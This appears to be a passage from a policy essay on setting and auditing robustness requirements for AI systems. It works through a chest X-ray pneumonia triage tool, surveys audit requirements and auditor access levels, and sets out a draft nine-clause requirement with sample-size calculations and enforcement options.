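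But the important boundaries in lending and hiring are often invisible. Cones mark a closed lane, but an applicant whose employer is about to fail may look exactly like last year's good borrowers. The lender learns of the change only when repayments stop, months later. The problem is worse in hiring, because an employer never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

Refusing to operate also has different consequences for cars and hiring tools. Suspending driverless cars in snow inconveniences everyone in the city, but a hiring tool that rejects unfamiliar CVs as outside its domain may exclude people with foreign degrees or career breaks, whom fairness rules often aim to protect. A domain limit for such a tool would therefore need prompt human review of applicants outside it and a check on whether they fared worse.

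General-purpose assistants are the hardest case because they have no obvious list of conditions to test. A user can go from asking about a recipe to asking about a drug dose within one conversation. A developer's declared domain of "ordinary questions in English" would be too vague to test or enforce.

A company that builds a product on such a model can set narrower limits. The X-ray company could limit its report-writing assistant to chest X-rays of adults and to three languages, and block other requests. It could also restrict the assistant's actions, for instance by letting it draft a report but not send one. Software can enforce this limit without judging whether a request is unusual, much as Waymo can keep its cars off a freeway without the cars having to recognise a closed lane.

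## What auditors need, and a robustness requirement written out

Declared limits and pass marks protect patients only if someone other than the seller checks them. An auditor does this by comparing the seller's robustness claim with test results and other evidence. In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published a list of what a robustness audit should cover. They found no earlier study that derived requirements for such audits and asked practitioners about them.

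### What practitioners want from a robustness audit

The researchers screened 2,890 records, kept 74 academic studies and drew 43 requirements from them. Each requirement states what an audit should address but leaves the method open. For example, an audit should state which conditions it excludes, use data that cover the people and settings in the claim, disclose who chose and paid the auditor, and specify which changes require a new assessment.

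In July and August 2026, 128 researchers and practitioners rated the requirements on a five-point scale. They agreed in 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings, were neutral in 12.9% and disagreed in 5.9%. Compatibility with a system's existing infrastructure had the most support (88.3%), followed by checks on data quality (87.5%).

The requirements to give more say to the people most exposed to failures (71.9%) and to apply training methods that make a model more robust (73.4%) both fell below the researchers' 75% threshold for strong support. One respondent warned against "a conflation of auditing with engineering", which may explain some of the reluctance. An auditor who helped retrain the X-ray tool would later have to judge their own work. In the final version, auditors only assess whether such training helped.

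Independent review barely reached the 75% threshold, with 75.8% in agreement and 20.3% neutral. Two fewer supporters would have put it below. Standardised metrics were popular overall but drew the most disagreement of any requirement (10.9%). Several respondents wanted common terms and reporting rules without having to use identical tests everywhere.

Others objected to the burden. One worried about "over-burdening low risk systems", and another opposed reassessment after every minor change. The researchers kept all 43 requirements but reworded many of them. Two respondents had pointed out that the requirements didn't cover models, data and services from outside suppliers, so the researchers added a 44th on these, which nobody rated.

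The survey measured opinion, mostly that of people early in their careers. About 57% of respondents were aged 18 to 24, roughly four in five had three years' experience or less of assessing robustness, and only 42 of the 128 had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. Of the 1,720 people invited through GitHub and LinkedIn, 143 replied. Respondents could also easily agree that an audit should be well documented, because agreeing committed them to nothing. Deloitte, which sells audits, provided some of the funding but had no role in the study.

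Nobody has yet shown that audits based on the list catch more faults. The researchers suggest having several auditors assess the same system and comparing their conclusions. A harder test would be to give the auditors an X-ray tool with a known weakness and see how many find it.

### What each level of access can establish

What an auditor can conclude depends on what the company lets them see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish between querying a system, examining its internal workings and reading the records of its development. For the X-ray tool, the differences would look like this:

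| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Run new images and count missed cases and false flags | Why the tool fails, and whether the company trained it on the test images |
| Model internals | Calculate which small changes to an image are most likely to cause an error, and look for reliance on irrelevant marks | How the company collected its data and why it chose this version |
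| Development records | See which hospitals supplied images, how many versions the company tried and what its own tests found | How the final version behaves |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor almost always needs to at least query the finished system. Records alone are not enough because models trained in the same way can behave differently, as they did in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments. In the paper's analogy, querying the system is like crash-testing a car, and also having access to its internals is like inspecting every part as well.

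Queries can prove that a system has a failure, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that it has none. Casper and colleagues add that a company that knows the test in advance can adjust the system's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying fault.

Auditors can search for failures much more efficiently with internal access to a model. An auditor limited to queries has to try many alterations to find a harmful change to an X-ray. With internal access, the auditor can calculate how each pixel affects the score and change the ones that matter most. Resistance to that stronger attack gives more assurance than resistance to random noise. Tools for interpreting a model's internal workings are less mature, and Casper and colleagues describe them as imperfect.

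Development records can reveal a questionable decision before anyone sees its effects. Around 2017, one of Facebook's ranking formulas gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, this amplified emotional content, and the company did not detect the problems until 2019. An auditor who had read the formula could have asked the company to justify the weighting.

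Auditors also need time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for the developers of the most advanced models, ties the confidence an auditor can express to the length and depth of the audit. Its lowest level involves a few weeks of queries and limited internal information, while one of the higher levels requires several years of oversight, full access to the model and authority to examine any area of concern.

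A maker of X-ray software would rarely need anything so extensive. An auditor can measure sensitivity on a new scanner with queries alone. The auditor also needs some of the records, mainly to confirm that the test hospitals supplied no training data. Internal access is worthwhile when the claim covers deliberate attacks, or when the tool fails and nobody knows why.

### Spain's practical guide

Spain's AI agency has tried to turn Article 15 into steps that a company can follow. The guide from AESIA (2025), which came out of a Spanish pilot for testing AI under supervision, is not binding. It sets out six steps:

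1. Set robustness goals and choose metrics for them.
2. Plan experiments.
3. Run the experiments and record the data and results.
4. Compare the results with the goals.
5. Interpret the results together, including how they change over time.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough and, if it isn't, return to an earlier step.

The company must also document the minimum acceptable value for each metric. If the system can no longer meet a minimum, the company must give its customers a way to alert a human operator or stop the system. AESIA recommends an automatic shutdown if the people responsible do not respond to an alert within a safe time. The company must update the documentation after each retraining or relevant change in the conditions of use.

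This is more useful than Article 15 alone, because a hospital could ask for the minimum values and the records of the experiments. But the company still chooses the metrics and the minimums. The annex on robustness metrics contains mostly ordinary performance measures, which are of little use for judging robustness unless the company compares them before and after a change.

In one worked example, a company tests software that helps the police identify false reports. It randomly changes 5% of the words in existing reports and checks how the verdicts change. This could show that a single keyword has too much influence. Like other artificial changes, it provides weaker evidence of how the software handles real variation. Reports from a region that supplied no training data would be a better test.

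The sixth step also has a gap, because repeated testing makes a substandard tool more likely to pass by luck. AESIA tells companies to repeat the process "until the established robustness goal is reached", and the remedies it permits include rethinking the experiments. If a substandard tool has a 5% chance of passing any one test, its chance of passing at least one of five independent tests is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A binding rule would need to require new images for each attempt and a record of every failure.

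### A draft requirement for the X-ray tool

The following text is an illustration. It does not come from any law or standard, and its numbers are examples.

> 1. *System and purpose.* This requirement covers one named version of the tool, including its image-processing software and cut-off score. The tool moves X-rays that suggest pneumonia to the front of the queue. A radiologist reads every image.
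> 2. *Declared conditions.* The tool may assess X-rays of adults in emergency departments taken on five named scanner models, two of them portable. The company must give a reason for each foreseeable condition it leaves out.
> 3. *Metric.* The test measures the share of patients with pneumonia whom the tool flags (sensitivity) and the share of patients without pneumonia whom it flags. Two radiologists who cannot see the tool's output make each reference diagnosis, and a third settles disagreements.
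> 4. *Floor for each condition.* The tool must flag at least 90% of pneumonia cases and no more than 15% of other patients. It must meet both limits on each scanner model, and separately for women, men, adults under 65 and adults aged 65 or over.
> 5. *Sample size.* For each scanner model, the authority selects 400 patients with pneumonia and 1,000 without, from at least ten hospitals that supplied no training data. The tool passes if it misses no more than 29 of the 400 and wrongly flags no more than 130 of the 1,000. It must also pass for each patient group with the same level of confidence.
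> 6. *Images outside the conditions.* If the image file records an unlisted scanner or a child's age, or lacks either detail, the tool gives no result and leaves the image in the ordinary queue. Declining any other image of a patient with pneumonia counts as a missed case.
> 7. *Monitoring trigger.* Every quarter, the company reviews the latest 200 confirmed pneumonia cases on each scanner model, from all hospitals combined. If the tool missed more than 20, the company must investigate. If it missed 28 or more, clause 8 applies.
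> 8. *Fallback.* Hospitals switch the tool off for that scanner model within one day and read those images in order of arrival. The company informs the authority within three days.
> 9. *New tests.* The company repeats the test after it changes the model, the cut-off or the image processing, after a supplier changes a component, before it adds a scanner model, and before it ends a suspension. Each hospital checks the tool locally before first use, after replacing a scanner and after changing how it records pneumonia.

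The pass mark of 29 misses is stricter than 90% sensitivity because a tool can do better on a sample of cases than it would overall. A tool with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would miss 29 or fewer of 400 cases only about 4% of the time. One with a true sensitivity of 95% would pass about 98% of the time on each scanner model, and about 90% of the time on all five (0.98⁵).

Requiring a tool to pass on every scanner model doesn't make mistaken approval more likely, because a tool that is weak on one model must still pass that model's test. But it does make a good tool more likely to fail on at least one model. With the 179 cases calculated earlier for a single hospital, a tool with 95% sensitivity had an 80% chance of passing. Its chance of passing on all five scanner models would be only 33%, which is why the draft requires 400 cases.

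These figures again assume independent cases, but cases from the same hospital tend to resemble one another. Suppose ten hospitals each supply 40 cases, and the tool's true sensitivity averages 90% but varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The 400 cases would then provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. An authority that expects more variation should use more hospitals and fewer cases from each.

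The draft requirement is weaker than the precise claim at the start, which was 90% sensitivity at every hospital. Proving that separately for fifty hospitals would take at least 450 pneumonia cases at each. The draft instead requires proof for each scanner model and relies on local checks and monitoring for individual hospitals, so a hospital with unusual patients could still fall below 90% for a while before anyone noticed.

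The rules after approval are deliberately more lenient than the entry test. Any doubt before sale counts against the company, but once approved, the tool stays in use until there is good evidence that it has fallen below the floor. If its sensitivity dropped to 84%, a review of 200 cases would trigger a suspension about 80% of the time. A tool that still caught 95% would almost never reach even the 21 misses that start an investigation.

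### What the clauses rest on

Parts of the draft requirement resemble a draft specification from the World Health Organization (WHO, 2024) for software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays in place of a human reader. The manufacturer must name the software version and its release date, limit use to people aged 15 or over and to digital images, and list conditions that could impair performance. If some of the evidence comes from an earlier version, the manufacturer must explain why later changes do not invalidate it. WHO would check compliance through surveillance audits and remove failing products from its approved list.

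| Clause | Main support | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System and purpose | D'Amour and colleagues' near-identical models, which diverged on unfamiliar images; WHO's rule on versions | Strong |
| 2. Declared conditions | Permits for driverless cars | Good where software can detect the limit |
| 3. Metric | The sepsis model, whose measured performance depended partly on the definition of sepsis | Strong |
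| 4. Floor for each condition | Calculations showing how averages hide weak groups | Strong for separate floors; the 90% is a judgement |
| 5. Sample size | Probability theory; the losses that Koh and colleagues found at a new hospital | Strong if cases are nearly independent |
| 6. Images outside the conditions | China's limits on unnecessary refusals by chatbots | An analogy, untested for X-ray tools |
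| 7. Monitoring trigger | The sepsis studies and the arithmetic above | Weaker, because doctors may miss the same cases as the tool |
| 8. Fallback | California's ban on freeways only; AESIA's advice on shutdowns | Moderate |
| 9. New tests | The FDA's change plans; the survey's 44th requirement | Good for changes to the tool, weaker for local checks |

In *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) have already tested one X-ray tool against a floor of the kind in clause 4, WHO's target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for screening tests. They used images of 501 people with tuberculosis and 938 without, from screening studies in South African communities. The tool's developers had no access to the images.

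The product missed the target. With the cut-off set to catch 90% of cases, its specificity was 44.9%, so it flagged 55% of people without tuberculosis. That cut-off was 5 on a scale of 100, whereas the developer had calibrated the product at 50. The product also performed worse in people with HIV (AUROC 0.76, compared with 0.85 in others).

The study shows why clause 1 of the draft should fix the cut-off as part of the system, why clause 4 needs a cap on false flags as well as a floor on sensitivity, and why someone other than the company should choose the patient groups. It also shows that independent testing is feasible, since the researchers calculated that they needed at least 138 cases and 138 other people and collected far more.

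### Three ways to give the draft force

A regulator could put the same nine clauses into a technical standard, an audit duty or a condition of use. The choice affects who sets the number and what happens when a tool fails.

| | Technical standard | Audit duty | Deployment condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the 90% | A standards committee for chest imaging | The regulator or, if the rule is silent, the company | The authority that permits the tool, or the hospital that buys it |
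| Who checks it | The company, and an outside assessor where the law requires one | An independent auditor | Hospitals and the company, under the authority's supervision |
| What follows a failure | The company cannot rely on the standard to show compliance | A bad report, and more only if the rule says so | Use stops in the affected condition |

In the layered system that Tamponi and colleagues propose, a general standard could supply the nine headings and a chest-imaging standard could fill in the scanner models and the 90%. This would fit the advice of Owotogbe and colleagues, who urge standards bodies to agree on what a robustness claim must contain rather than impose one test or threshold on every kind of system.

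A standard with numbers would also make compliance easier to check. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has completed and recorded robustness tests, from matters of judgement. These include whether the tests cover all relevant scenarios and whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use. Under the draft, the authority makes those judgements before the test, and afterwards someone only has to count the misses.

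The weakness of this route is that harmonised standards are voluntary. If the X-ray tool missed 35 of the 400 cases, the company could argue that it met Article 15 in some other way, and the authority would have to show that it didn't.

Under an *audit duty*, the company would have to let an independent auditor run the test in clause 5 before sale and after each change. The rule should specify what the auditor may see and how to judge the result. New York's hiring law left much of this open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules require enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't explain how to assess that, and that they leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool and interpret the evidence. Clauses 3 to 5 would leave much less room for convenient choices.

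An auditor whom the company selects and pays has a reason to be lenient. The authority could instead assign auditors and charge companies a fee to cover the cost. The requirement also needs a consequence, or a company could receive a bad report and keep selling its tool. The simplest consequence would be to bar a tool from sale until it passes the audit.

A *deployment condition* applies at the point of use. The authority would permit the tool on the five scanner models, and permission for any one of them would lapse if clause 8 applied. If the tool fell below the floor on one portable model, hospitals could still use it on the other four. Hospitals could start without new legislation by writing clauses 6 to 9 into their purchase contracts, although a small hospital may have little power to insist on them.

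This route also suits decisions that depend on the hospital. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a review, notes that the value of such software depends on how users set the threshold, its fit with the clinical workflow and the capacity for confirmatory tests. A hospital with one radiologist on duty may be unable to handle false flags for 15% of patients, even if a larger one can.

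The routes work best together. A standard can supply the method, an auditor can run the test, and the penalty for failing can be losing permission to use the tool. A medical authority should set the required sensitivity, because someone with public responsibility has to decide whether seeing some patients sooner justifies making others wait longer. If 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, a sensitivity of 90% means that 45 of them are flagged and seen sooner. The other five wait longer than they would have without the tool, because flagged patients go ahead of them.

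### Objections to a fixed requirement

**Fixed thresholds go out of date.** In 2025 WHO replaced its targets for tuberculosis screening tests, about ten years after it issued the first ones, partly because portable X-ray machines and AI had changed what was possible. Products change faster than these targets. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that all three products behind WHO's 2021 recommendation had since come out in new versions. A law should therefore set out the nine headings and leave the numbers to a schedule that the authority reviews every two or three years. Between reviews, the AI Act's duty to reduce risks as far as technically feasible would still apply to a company that could do better than the minimum.

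A threshold can also exclude a tool that would do some good. Although the tuberculosis product missed WHO's target, Scott and colleagues estimated that using it to decide who needed a laboratory test would cut the cost of each case found and treated by 20–53%. The diagnostic yield would be lower, at 40–59% compared with 65% if everyone had the laboratory test. A poor country might reasonably accept that trade-off. The authority could grant an exception for a stated use, with the measured figures published, but it should not let the company set a lower threshold for itself.

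**Companies will declare only easy conditions.** Clause 6 discourages this, since a company that lists one scanner model can sell the tool only for that model. It is a weaker deterrent for conditions that the software cannot detect. For example, a company could exclude people with weakened immune systems, but an image file would not show who they were. The authority therefore has to choose the patient groups and the hospitals. It should also reject any exclusion that hospitals could not realistically follow.

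**Small firms cannot afford the tests.** The draft requires images from 7,000 patients, each read twice. At two minutes a reading, that is about 470 hours, or almost 12 weeks of full-time work for one radiologist, not counting the time to settle disagreements between readings. Finding the images would take even more work. If 5% of patients had pneumonia, finding 400 cases would require going through about 8,000 patients for each scanner model, unless hospitals could identify confirmed cases from their records.

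This is the most serious practical objection, but exempting small firms would be a poor answer, because a missed pneumonia does the same harm whoever made the software. A public body could instead maintain a shared collection of test images. If ten companies used it, each one's share of the reading time would fall to about 47 hours. The body would have to keep the images secret, replace them regularly and limit the number of attempts, or companies would gradually learn to pass the test without improving their tools. A small firm could also start with one scanner model and 1,400 patients. A lighter requirement would be sensible for systems that can do little harm, as some of the survey's respondents argued.

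Disclosing most of the results in this draft would not help attackers. An attacker gains very little from knowing that a tool catches 92% of cases on one scanner model and 95% on another, while a hospital needs those figures to decide whether to buy it. Details of a successful attack could help attackers, so an auditor could report them in full to the company and the authority and publish only the verdict.

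Access to the model itself carries a greater risk, because a leak could expose trade secrets or make attacks easier. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests giving each auditor only the access their task requires. Governance auditors would read policy documents, and technical evaluators would work with the model in a secure room with no outside network connection and no way to export data. Casper and colleagues describe another option, in which auditors run their analyses through an interface that does not let them copy the model.

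They acknowledge that such interfaces are still hard to design, since some outputs could let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model. But other industries manage comparable risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. If a company still refuses access, the auditor should state in the audit report what they could not examine and limit their conclusion accordingly. An auditor who had only queried the X-ray tool could confirm its sensitivity on five scanner models, but should not certify that it resists attack.
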